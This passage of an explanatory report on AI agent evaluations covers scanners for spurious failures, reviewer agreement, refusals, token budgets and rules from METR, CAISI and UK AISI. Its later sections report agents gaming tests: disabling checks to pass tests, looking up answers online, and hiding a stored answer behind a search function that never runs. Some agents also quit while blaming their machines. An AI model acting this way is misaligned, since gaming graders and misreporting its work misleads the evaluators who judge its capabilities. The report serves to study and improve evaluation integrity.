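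The researchers then compared the scanner's labels with a person's. On 400 samples, the two chose the same one of the four categories 99% of the time. (The guide names GPT-5 as the model under test but gives the result for Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model this figure describes.) The researchers also found agents that had abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that their virtual machine had a problem. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include these cases and ran the scanner again.

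That revision could complicate a search for spurious failures, because an agent that blames its machine may be right. In the joint testing exercise, for example, one puzzle required a download that the agent's machine couldn't make. An agent that gave up and blamed the machine would now count as refusing. The failure would be spurious under either label, but the refusal label could lead reviewers to change the prompt, which wouldn't fix the machine.

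Evaluators should also test a revised scanner on transcripts that weren't used to revise it, because the changes may only work on the examples that were. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole validation whenever the scanner's model changes, because models may respond differently to the same instructions.

Refusals are fairly easy to identify. The guide treats them as objective enough for one researcher to label, but deciding whether a broken tool spoiled a run often requires knowing how the task should work.

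### Missed faults and false alarms

Two numbers measure how well a scanner works. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real faults that it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 failed runs had a broken tool. If a scanner flags 100 runs, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a scanner when faults are rare. A scanner that never flagged anything would classify 95% of these runs correctly but miss every fault.

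If a person checks each flag, a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read the transcript. A missed fault is worse, because the run remains in the results as a zero and nobody has a reason to look at it again. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators who check flags by hand should therefore accept many false alarms to get higher recall. If nobody checks the flags, a false alarm does more damage, because the evaluators may exclude a real failure or credit it as a success.

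A scanner doesn't have to catch every affected run to be useful. Once a reviewer has confirmed a fault, such as the scaffold cutting off long instructions, a programmer can fix it for all tasks. If the fault affected 20 runs and the scanner had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would almost certainly catch at least one. In practice the misses won't be independent, since a scanner that misses a fault in one run will probably miss it in others.

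Recall is much harder to measure than precision because people have to look for faults in the unflagged transcripts as well as check the flagged ones. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a usable measurement needs about 100 confirmed faults. If one transcript in ten has a fault, somebody has to read about 1,000 to find that many. The researchers found so few clear faults in their development transcripts that they created more by changing tasks and prompts. They used these artificial faults to improve their scanners, but not in the final test.

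### CAISI's advice

CAISI built its AI reviewers to catch cheating, but most of what it learned should also apply to spurious failures. It recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, because people can remove false alarms later but may never learn about behavior the reviewers missed. CAISI asked its own reviewers to flag any internet search, or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then checked the flags and used the reviewers' mistakes to refine the instructions.

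For broken tools, the equivalent would be to flag every failed tool call, but on some benchmarks this would flag too many runs. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found tool-calling errors in 98% of failed runs and in all the successful ones. It might be better to start by flagging runs in which the same error kept recurring or the agent never found a way around it.

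CAISI also combines the judgements of several models. During development of its reviewers, disagreements between the models pointed to unclear rules. In the finished system, combining their scores gives a finer measure of confidence and reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.

The reviewers did better when given information that wasn't in the transcript. Some struggled to tell whether the agent had passed the task, so CAISI told them. Giving them the intended solution made them significantly more reliable, particularly on security puzzles, where designers hide the flag in many different ways. In the order-file example, a reviewer with the original task description could see at once that the agent's copy was missing the last two sentences.

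Reviewers also performed best when CAISI gave them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For a scanner that looks for broken tools, an example to flag might be a machine that can't look up any website's address, and an example to ignore might be an agent mistyping an address. CAISI wrote separate lists of examples for each benchmark. It also had the reviewers give the number of the relevant message so that people could find it quickly, and it saved people's verdicts for testing later versions of the reviewers.

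### Barriers on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In 2025, the leaderboard's researchers used GPT-5 to label 2,184 of their transcripts, drawn from four benchmarks. They ran it through Docent, a tool for searching transcripts. GPT-5's instructions covered six kinds of behavior. The one closest to spurious failures was the *environmental barrier*, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software package that the agent couldn't load.

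GPT-5 flagged barriers in 56% of failed tasks on AssistantBench (which tests web research), 44% on SciCode, and 40% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. The flags don't show that the barriers caused these failures. On SciCode, GPT-5 also flagged a barrier in 28% of the runs that solved at least part of the task. On AssistantBench, it flagged one in only 2% of successes, but the gap exists largely because the instructions limited the label to runs that ended without a final answer.

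To check the scanner, people reviewed samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs. Precision was 87% for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% for a similar label on the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench, and 100% for a label on CORE-Bench that marked agents checking their own work. These results are good, but none concerns environmental barriers. The researchers didn't measure recall for any label, because finding missed cases in such long transcripts is much harder than checking flags. The true share of failures with a barrier could therefore be well above or below the reported figures.

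The scan's clearest success was finding a scaffold bug that led the researchers to discard a set of results. The scaffold came from TAU-bench's official repository and gave the model worked examples, some of which were actual test cases. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold by the time they found out. Volume probably wasn't the main obstacle. The examples were presumably in the prompt of every run, so even a small sample would have contained the evidence, but a reader would have had to recognise them as part of the test.

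### Searching for broken tools

In a July 2026 study, Mohl and colleagues measured recall as well as precision and tested scanners on faults much more like METR's bugs. They wrote separate scanners for tool failures and unclear answer formats, and two more for faults that can produce undeserved successes. They ran every scanner with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

People and scanners graded every fault from 0 to 3. For tool failures in the order-file example, the grades might look like this:

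- *0, no evidence.* All the tools work, and the agent misreads the refund column.
- *1, potential.* A command times out once, but the agent's own slow program may be to blame.
- *2, clear.* One tool crashes, but the agent gets the same result with another.
- *3, impactful.* The tool for writing files is broken, so the agent can't create answer.txt.

The study counted a grade of 2 or 3 as a fault. Only a 3 on a failed run comes close to METR's definition of a spurious failure, because a 2 means the fault didn't appear to affect the result.

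The final test of the tool-failure scanners covered 895 transcripts, and people checked 167 of them. They deliberately checked a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, then corrected for this by weighting each checked transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. The table shows the weighted results for the two kinds of fault that can cause spurious failures.

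| Scanner | Tool failure: recall | Tool failure: precision | Answer format: recall | Answer format: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% | 25% | 37% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% | 45% | 31% |
| Higher of the two grades | 78% | 15% | 61% | 30% |
| Average grade, rounded down | 10% | 17% | 15% | 40% |

Both models did badly at finding broken tools. Five out of six of GPT-5.4's flags were wrong, and Sonnet 4.6 could hardly distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. Taking the higher of the two models' grades helped with unclear answer formats, where the models evidently caught different cases, but helped very little with tool failures. CAISI's advice to combine models may therefore work only if each model is reasonably good at detecting the problem.

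The recall figures for tool failures are also very uncertain because the checked transcripts contained only ten confirmed cases. GPT-5.4 found nine of them, but its weighted recall is below 90% because the case it missed represents a larger number of unflagged transcripts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 100%.

Missing context probably explains many of the false alarms. CORE-Bench intentionally leaves some software packages for the agent to install, and GPT-5.4 often reported their absence as a tool failure. Sonnet 4.6 treated the missing packages as part of the test. These installation problems were also by far the most common reason for failure on the benchmark's medium tasks, and they hid other faults, such as command timeouts and failed calls to outside services.

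Better scanners are likely to improve on these results, because the researchers spread their effort over several kinds of fault, didn't try to optimise any one scanner and chose mid-priced models. However, the people who checked the test transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the output from labellers.

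### The cost of scanning and checking

In the UK case study, running one language-model scanner on 90 failed transcripts cost about £30, or 33p per transcript. Scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 if the rest were as long. The real cost might be lower, since the shorter transcripts in that study tended to be successes. Running five scanners on each of two models would raise the cost tenfold, to about £21,000. Paying an expert £50 an hour to spend 15 minutes on each transcript would cost about £80,000.

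Keyword searches cost almost nothing and are often good enough for faults that produce a standard error message. For example, one of the example scanners from Dubois and colleagues searches the tools' output for "command not found".

Most of the cost of using a language-model scanner may come from checking its flags. Suppose a scanner matched GPT-5.4's results for tool failures. Those results imply that slightly under 3% of transcripts had a fault and that the model wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. Out of 6,390 transcripts, the scanner would flag about 810, of which only about 130 would have a real fault, and it would miss about 45 other faults. Checking the flags at 15 minutes each would take about 200 hours and cost £10,000, which is nearly five times the cost of the scan but an eighth of the cost of reading every transcript. Raising the scanner's precision would probably save more money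 than running it on a cheaper model.

### Faults that the transcript doesn't show

Even careful reading can't reveal a fault that left no trace in the transcript. Mohl and colleagues note that scanners are poorly suited to problems in the scoring program or the test environment. In the example with the decimal comma, the transcript shows an agent writing the correct total to the correct file. Somebody has to look at the scoring program, or run it on the saved answer, to discover that it can't read the number.

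The leaderboard's researchers describe a similar problem with rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send to a model provider. If a scaffold neither retries a rejected request nor reports the error, the run ends and the evaluation records a wrong answer.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference it makes to look beyond the transcript. Agents carried out whole research projects, from forming a hypothesis to writing a report, in 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Three experts labelled 50 of these runs using a list of 45 types of failure, and the researchers compared two automated judges against the experts' labels. A language model that received only the transcript had a recall of 63.5% and a precision of 70.2%. An agent that could also examine the code, data, logs and reports, and run code itself, had a recall of 80.7%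 and a precision of 85.4%.

Fei and colleagues conclude that detecting some failures requires access to these files. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file access, because the second judge also had more structured instructions and an automatic check that sent weak analyses back. The experts had also used the same 50 runs to refine the list of failures, so both judges might do worse on new runs.

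In one of their cases, an agent had to search for the best settings for correcting errors in a quantum computer. It submitted a program with a working search function, but the program ran this function only if somebody changed a setting, which the test never did. By default, it returned an answer that the agent had stored in advance. A reviewer could work this out by tracing which code runs, and the agent's comments described the arrangement. But a reviewer who saw only that the program contained a working search could easily conclude that the answer came from it. Running the program with its default settings and recording which functions it calls would show whether the search ran.

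The same approach can help with spurious failures. If an agent's program fails because of a missing package, a reviewer can install the package and run the program again. This takes little compute because it doesn't involve the model. The rerun shows whether the program would have worked with the package installed, but not what the agent would have done next.

To find out whether correcting a failure would have led to success, evaluators have to restart the agent from the point of failure, as METR did for its ten patched runs. The leaderboard's researchers couldn't afford to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure and replay the run from there. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a correction would have led to success or just exposed the next mistake. The problem gets worse as runs accumulate more mistakes. Fei and colleagues counted 12,712 failures in 800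 runs, or about 16 per run, and a list that long doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Very long runs

Agents can now use 100 million tokens or more on a single task, and their transcripts may not fit in a scanner's context window. Even when they do, language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts. According to Dubois and colleagues, nobody has established how quickly a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

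The usual remedy is to split the transcript into pieces and scan each separately. This increases false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of pieces and each run has 200 pieces, about 87% of sound runs will get at least one false flag. Splitting can also separate a fault from its consequences. A tool might save a damaged file early in a run, and the agent might open it thousands of messages later. A scanner that reads only the later piece would probably attribute the wrong result to the agent.

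Summaries are quicker to review than full transcripts but can leave out evidence the reviewer needs. Mohl and colleagues cite tests of BenchGuard, an automated benchmark auditor. On one scientific benchmark, adding full transcripts raised its recall from 83.3% to 91.7% with one model. On another benchmark, where only summaries were available, the results were inconsistent.

A person who checks a flag in such a run will usually read only the messages around it. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with about five turns on either side. This should be enough for a crash, whose cause and effect are close together. It won't work when the scaffold cut off the instructions at the start of the run, since the agent's mistake may not appear until the end. Evaluators can catch that fault much more easily with a simple program that compares the first prompt of every run with the original task description.

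## How much does the verdict depend on the reviewer?

To call a failure spurious, a reviewer has to decide which mistake caused it, whether that mistake is easy to fix, and whether the fix would work on other tasks. The transcript is good evidence about the mistake, but the reviewer has to predict how easy and general a fix would be, because nobody has run the agent with it. Two careful reviewers can therefore agree on everything that happened in a run and still label it differently.

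### Which mistake, and how easy to fix?

Suppose the agent with the order file misreads the refund column early. Later, it ignores a warning from its own check that the total looks wrong. It then spends its remaining tokens on a report nobody asked for and never writes answer.txt. A reviewer who blames the misread column will probably call the failure real, while one who blames the unwanted report may call it spurious, because a line in the prompt might have prevented the report.

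A rule can tell reviewers which mistake to pick, but different rules lead to different choices. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues had annotators find the earliest step that showed an actionable problem, which here is the misread column. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking a language model where the agent departed from the standard solution. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of agents that discuss their answers with each other, concludes that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake, which would point to the ignored warning.

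People agree fairly well when they have one rule and some training. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs in which groups of agents worked together on web tasks. All three annotators independently picked the same step in 74% of the runs, and at least two did in 96%. In most runs, however, only two or three steps came before the one finally chosen, so the annotators may not have had to search far.

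The guess about the fix is harder to check. A reviewer who knows the right answer can usually think of a sentence that would have prevented the mistake, which can make the fix look easier than it is. A METR researcher described roughly this problem when estimating that only about half of METR's "spurious" failures were easy to fix. To judge whether a fix is general, the reviewer also has to imagine its effect on tasks where the agent currently does well.

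### Giving up early

METR counts a failure as spurious if the agent gave up with plenty of budget left. The best argument for this is that a user can tell an agent that stops too soon to carry on, and a scaffold can do the same automatically.

But persistence may be part of the capability. Somebody who abandons every hard problem after an hour can't do a month-long project, however skilled they are. Prompting the model to keep going may also have failed already. In UK AISI's case study, models A1, B2 and B3 gave up despite automatic reminders to continue and instructions in the system prompt to be tenacious and work without user input. Their messages tended to get longer as a run went on, and B2's and B3's also seemed to become less coherent, so the models may have given up because they had trouble with long tasks.

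In one message, A1 blamed its lack of access to "the critical program files". If the files were missing, this was a task bug and A1 was right to stop. If A1 had overlooked them, the failure was probably real. A reviewer would have to inspect the machine to find out.

In a later study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. After each answer, the scaffold invited the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach. Even in a version where the model wasn't told whether its answer was right, further attempts raised the share of runs with a correct answer by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The published gains and ratios imply that roughly a tenth to a quarter of the runs that began with a wrong answer later produced a right one.

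This simple change produced a meaningful improvement, but the researchers credited any correct answer, even if the model later replaced it. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

In the other version, the scaffold flagged wrong answers to the model. Many models then kept submitting essentially the same answer, and the researchers ended a run after three such answers in a row. This accounted for 61% of the failed runs on TerminalBench (command-line tasks), and for 86% to 99% on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). These models had stopped producing new answers, so a reviewer who assumed that any agent that stopped early would have succeeded with more encouragement would be wrong most of the time.

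### Refusals

METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them. This makes sense if the evaluators are worried about someone stealing the model and retraining it, but less sense if they want to know what the public can do with a model that stays on the developer's servers, since refusals are then one of the safeguards in the product being tested.

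UK AISI defines an "issue" in two ways. One definition depends on the claim being made, and the other on whether slightly more elicitation would remove the problem. To apply the first, a reviewer may need to know what threat the test is meant to represent and how the results will be used in a risk assessment.

The claim-based and elicitation-based definitions can disagree about whether a failure is an issue. A refusal might survive every change to the prompt but disappear after a month of fine-tuning. If the claim is about what a well-funded thief could do, the refusal is an issue under the claim-based definition but not under the elicitation-based one, because a month of work isn't a slight change. The reverse can happen when a company tests a finished accounting agent whose built-in prompt causes formatting mistakes that a slightly better prompt would remove. If customers can't change the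 prompt, the mistakes are an issue only under the elicitation-based definition, because they don't undermine a claim about how well the product works.

It seems better to decide first what claim the test should support. Some reviewers disagree about whose abilities the test should represent, such as a thief's or a customer's, and reading more of the transcripts won't resolve that. Once the evaluators have chosen, they still have to guess how much elicitation that person could realistically do, but the guess is narrower.

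Many of model B4's refusals may have been spurious, but a spurious refusal doesn't show that the model would have succeeded. "Unknown" may be the most accurate label until somebody gets the model to attempt the task.

### Ambiguous instructions

Suppose the instructions for the order file tell the agent to leave out refunded orders, but some orders were only partly refunded. The agent drops those orders completely. The answer key subtracts only the refunded part, so the agent scores zero.

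One reviewer might call this a task bug because the agent's interpretation follows the literal wording, and one more sentence in the instructions would have prevented the failure. A test meant to measure data analysis shouldn't depend on guessing what the author meant.

Another reviewer might object that real instructions are rarely complete. A good analyst would notice a column of partial refunds, ask what the shop wanted the total for and realise that dropping whole orders would understate its income. If so, the agent lacked judgement, and a general instruction to "consider what the user wants" probably wouldn't supply it. (In practice, a careful analyst might report both totals, but the required answer file has room for only one number.)

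The evaluators can test which reading is reasonable by giving the instructions and the file to ten people who haven't seen the answer key. If five drop the orders, the task is ambiguous. If nine subtract the partial refunds, the agent probably misunderstood something most people would get right. The evaluators would still have to choose a cutoff, but they could do that before seeing the result.

### Running out of tokens

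An attacker may be willing to spend far more on a task than an evaluator did, so a failure caused by a token limit may be weak evidence of what the attacker could do. But planning within a budget is a useful skill, and an agent that wastes its budget on a hopeless approach has arguably shown a weakness. Models also differ in this skill. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve.

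McFadyen and colleagues measured how much larger budgets help. They gave their six models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and ran each task five times with feedback and five times without. They also included results from two earlier sets of cybersecurity tests. When a run's history exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary, so the run didn't have to end when the context window filled up.

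The table shows the average gain from increasing the budget from the usual published limit to the study's limit. Where published limits varied, the comparison starts from the highest. A score counted as levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Had scores levelled off at the study's limit? |
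|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | For the two oldest models, but generally not for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For most models, but only beyond the usual limit |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Not for any of the six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | For all six, within the usual limit |
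| 71 capture-the-flag tasks | – | 50 million | – | Not for any of the ten models |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | For two of five models |

The tasks that needed the larger budgets were therefore mostly mathematics problems and expert-level questions. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, so the gain is about 1.4 problems per model. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depended on the model getting feedback from the scaffold on whether its answers were correct. The gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

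TerminalBench's scores may still have been rising despite the small gain, since the study's limit was only about a third higher than the usual one. TerminalBench was also the only one of the five main benchmarks on which many failed runs used up the whole budget. With feedback, 39% of its failed runs did, compared with 14% on FrontierMath and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

These results make it hard to apply one label to every run that hits a limit. More tokens would probably fix a fair number of failures on FrontierMath at the usual limit, but very few on SWE-Bench Pro. The label can also depend on the model. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because it couldn't get any further, while the newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack, so a reviewer would learn little just from seeing both models reach the limit.

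How the tokens are split between runs can matter too. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score was 42% when models used all their tokens in one long run, and 61% when they used the same total across ten shorter runs and a question counted as solved if any run succeeded. On FrontierMath, the difference was less than 3 points, and the three newest models did worse with ten runs. So "it needed a bigger budget" is an incomplete diagnosis unless the reviewer also specifies how the agent would use the extra tokens.

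### How often do reviewers agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs that two reviewers label the same way. But some agreement happens by chance, especially if most runs have the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers label 100 failed runs as follows:

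| | Reviewer B: spurious | Reviewer B: real |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: spurious | 35 | 15 |
| Reviewer A: real | 15 | 35 |

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 runs and agree on 70. If each calls half of the runs spurious, they would agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Now suppose each calls only 10 runs spurious, and they agree on four of these. They then agree on 88 runs, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.33. When spurious runs are rare, raw agreement can be high even if reviewers mostly disagree about which runs are spurious.

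Published figures for how well reviewers agree on agent failures vary widely. Annotators using the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, a 2025 list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail, reached a reported kappa of 0.88. The list had been refined through repeated agreement checks, so this is probably close to the best that trained annotators can do with carefully adjusted definitions.

Luan and colleagues built four broader categories from the same taxonomy and trained their annotators on examples. Agreement on the main category of each failure was 0.62 by *Fleiss' kappa*, the version of kappa for three or more reviewers. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and changed the combined set of labels in 21% of the runs. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged failed runs by groups of agents. Their kappa was only 0.40 on whether the agents had properly "grounded" their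 conversation. Typical grounding failures include stating facts without confirming them.

Language models can do about as well as people at this kind of labelling. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* measured agreement between people with Jaccard, the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either used. It was 0.82 for broad types of failure and 0.73 for detailed ones. The automatic labels were compared with the final human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall and tends to be higher than Jaccard. They scored 0.91 and 0.84. Converted to F1, the human figures are about 0.90 and 0.84, though the conversion is approximate because the averages may weight runs differently.

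None of these studies measured how much reviewers agree on whether a failure was spurious or real, and no published measurement seems to exist. Reviewers would probably agree less on this than on the type of failure, since they would have to predict the effect of a fix as well as describe what happened.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers some indirect evidence. Of the 286 flagged tasks, the researcher working with AI agents rejected 200 and the engineers rejected 249, so they must have disagreed on at least 49. Even if they agreed on all the others, their kappa would be only about 0.51. They were judging only whether a task was broken, which should be easier than judging whether an agent's bad habit has a general fix.

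High agreement wouldn't prove the labels were right either, because reviewers who learned from the same examples could all overestimate how easily a prompt fixes bad planning.

### Incentives and free choices

People often have a reason to prefer one label. A developer that wants to show its model is safe to release benefits if reviewers call failures on dangerous tasks real, because measured capability stays low. The same developer may prefer "spurious" when it advertises the model's coding ability. An outside evaluator who depends on the developer for access may be reluctant to challenge either choice.

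Honest reviewers can also end up with a biased score. An unexpectedly low result, like the one that led Dubois and colleagues to read transcripts, is a sensible reason to look for faults. But if evaluators investigate only surprising scores, they will fix faults in results that contradict their expectations and leave similar faults in results that confirm them.

The score can depend heavily on how reviewers treat borderline cases. Suppose 100 runs include 30 successes, 15 clearly spurious failures, 35 clearly real ones and 20 that could be either. If the reviewers exclude only the clearly spurious failures, the score is 35%. If they also exclude the borderline ones, it rises to 46%, and if they count both groups as successes, it is 65%. The highest score is nearly twice the lowest, even though the reviewers labelled every clear case correctly.

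### Making the verdict less personal

Evaluators can remove some of this freedom by writing the rules before they read the test runs. UK AISI acknowledged that its manual review would have benefited from a tighter protocol, which could standardise what reviewers record and how they choose transcripts. For spurious failures, the rules should also specify the claim being tested, the most hours a fix can take and still count as easy, and how to treat refusals, early exits and exhausted budgets. Evaluators can work these rules out on the development set. If some test runs still fit none of the rules, evaluators can report the score with and without those runs.

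Two reviewers should then label each run independently, and the evaluators should publish their kappa with the score. Ideally, the reviewers also shouldn't know which model they are reading or how each label would affect its score. Hiding the model's identity may be difficult, since models have recognisable habits. UK AISI found that A1 used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages, and one of its resignations began with "My dearest friend".

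Publishing the individual labels helps outsiders more than publishing only the final ones. Luan and colleagues released their annotators' original and revised labels, with the reasons and evidence for them. A reader who disagrees with a rule can relabel the affected runs and recalculate the results. Evaluators who can't publish transcripts of dangerous tasks could still publish a label and a short, general reason for each run.

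They can also report several scores instead of one. In the example with 20 borderline runs, a strict and a lenient score would show how much the result depends on the reviewer. If both fall below the level at which a developer has to add safeguards, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. For token limits, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets. Readers can then choose the budget that fits the attacker or customer they have in mind, and no reviewer has to decide whether each run that ran out of tokens was a spurious failure.

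The most convincing way to test a diagnosis is to make the repair and run the agent again, but a successful rerun isn't enough to confirm it. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. More than half of the repeats failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. With this much variation, a failed task can also succeed by luck when rerun. In one case, a system failed to find weather records for New Year's Eve in Chicago. A rerun without any repair gave the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that it relied on general historical patterns, so the missing data had not been fixed.

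Luan and colleagues tested whether correcting a suspected problem rescued failed runs more often than chance would. They recorded every response from the model and its tools so that they could replay a failed run up to a chosen step, add an instruction aimed at the suspected problem and let the agents continue. They also intervened at other steps without evidence of a specific problem, which is close to the control missing from METR's ten patched runs. The targeted instruction rescued 20% of the 536 failures in one attempt, compared with 4% for intervening at a random step and 7% for up to three complete reruns.

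The targeted method used both a better step and a better instruction, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, or that the remaining 80% of failures were real. An automated judge chose the step and the type of instruction, each run got only one attempt, and the researchers used a single model. External services can also behave differently during a replay. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay for exceeding a rate limit.

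A repair that works on the failed task may not work on others. To find out, evaluators would have to run other tasks, including ones the agent already passes, with and without the change. If an instruction to be more persistent makes five failed runs succeed but causes eight previously successful ones to exhaust their budgets, the failure reflected a tradeoff, even if both reviewers had called it spurious.

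## Should successful runs be reviewed as closely?

In some successful runs, called *spurious successes*, the agent passes without doing what the task's designers wanted to test. Evaluators who correct faults only in failed runs leave these passes in the results, so their corrections can raise the score but never lower it.

In the earlier example of 100 runs, rerunning the 20 spurious failures raised the score from 30% to 36%. Suppose that in six of the original 30 successes, the agent copied the total from an answer key that a designer had left in its folder, and would have failed without the key. The fair score is then 30%, the same as before the review. The two kinds of error had cancelled out, so correcting only the spurious failures made the score less accurate.

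More generally, let u be the share of runs that succeeded spuriously, and v the share of those that the agent would have passed honestly. With p, s and q as before (the success rate, the share of spurious failures and their success rate after repair),

fair score = p + s·q − u·(1 − v)

The last term is never positive, so leaving it out makes the score too high unless u is zero or the agent would have passed all of those tasks anyway.

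### When an overestimate is the safer error

This upward bias may be acceptable in a test for dangerous capabilities, where underestimating a model is usually worse than overestimating it. The bias also makes reassuring results more convincing. If a model stays below a danger threshold even after every correction has raised its score, any undetected spurious successes would mean that its true score is even lower.

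Evaluators still have good reason to read the successful runs. A hard test usually produces few of them. If an agent passes three of 100 runs, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each can read all three in 45 minutes, while the 97 failures would take about 24 hours. Those three runs also matter a lot because a single success can be the whole basis for a claim that a model can do something dangerous. Overestimating a model's abilities causes problems too, such as delays and safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users.

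### Comparisons and trends

The bias is harder to defend when evaluators compare models, because it may not raise every model's score equally. METR's removal of seven faulty tasks raised the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by roughly the same amount, but spurious successes are less likely to cancel out because some models look for shortcuts more than others. Suppose two agents can each solve 40 of 100 tasks, and ten of the other 60 have a loophole. If only one of them uses the loopholes, it scores 50% and the other scores 40%. CAISI's *Background*, part of its work on cheating, warns that such a comparison effectively penalises models for following the intent of their instructions.

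Models can differ greatly in how often they cheat. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests in which the security company Gray Swan measured how often models pursued a higher score instead of the actual goal. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ordinary benchmarks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios built to look for it, so these rates are a poor guide to how much any model's benchmark scores are inflated. But they suggest that evaluators can't assume the inflation is similar for every model.

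Trends are less sensitive to this bias, as long as it is constant across models. If every model's time horizon is 30% too long, the doubling time is still correct. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found a similar pattern for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. A systematic error in these estimates could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

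The bias from reviewing only failures probably varies between models. Removing METR's seven faulty tasks had a proportionally larger effect on the stronger hypothetical agent than on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If better models gain more from each correction, correcting only failures will make progress look faster than it is. Growing numbers of undetected spurious successes would also do this.

### METR's rule for spurious successes

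METR's 2024 guidelines briefly cover spurious successes. METR recommends roughly the same procedure as for spurious failures, but it is more worried about gaming. A developer whose model has a worryingly high score could lower it by declaring many successes spurious. Wrongly declaring failures spurious wouldn't help this developer, because it would raise the score.

METR therefore wants evaluators to alter a task and run it again only if at least one of these conditions holds:

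- The agent or the task has a clear bug in its code, so that the task as implemented differs from its specification.
- New attempts by people show that the task is now significantly easier than when people first attempted it to set its difficulty.

In the order-file example, a grading program that accepts any number in answer.txt would meet the bug condition, because an agent could write "0" and pass. The other condition would apply if somebody released a free tool that totals this kind of file correctly. The code would still match the specification, but a task that once took people two hours might now take ten minutes.

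Both conditions require evidence that an outsider can check, either in the code or in the times people took. A reviewer's impression that the agent got lucky or didn't understand its own solution isn't enough. This standard is much higher than the one for failures, where a reviewer can act on an informed guess that a fix would be easy.

The remedy for a spurious success is also stricter. Evaluators can count a spurious failure as a success without another run, but METR's rule requires them to repair the task and let the agent try again before they change a success to a failure. An agent that has the skill can then pass legitimately, so a developer gains less from falsely claiming that a success was spurious.

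METR has a separate rule for solutions that a model may have memorised in training. Evaluators should collect specific evidence before they exclude a task with a high score. Long word-for-word quotations from an existing solution would count, and so would a high score from an agent that showed poor understanding of the task. If memorisation has significantly raised the score, evaluators exclude the task and recalculate the weights of the others. An unusually high score isn't enough by itself, although METR treats it as a reason to look for a problem. METR is also suspicious of any success on very hard tasks, because an agent may be able to pass them with a lucky guess.

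### Undeserved successes in CAISI's tests

CAISI's search of its past transcripts, published in December 2025, gives some idea of how common spurious successes were in its tests. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking an explicit rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI considers the evaluator's intent more important than the model's in judging whether a score is valid.

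They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The table shows how often each led to a success.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
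| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
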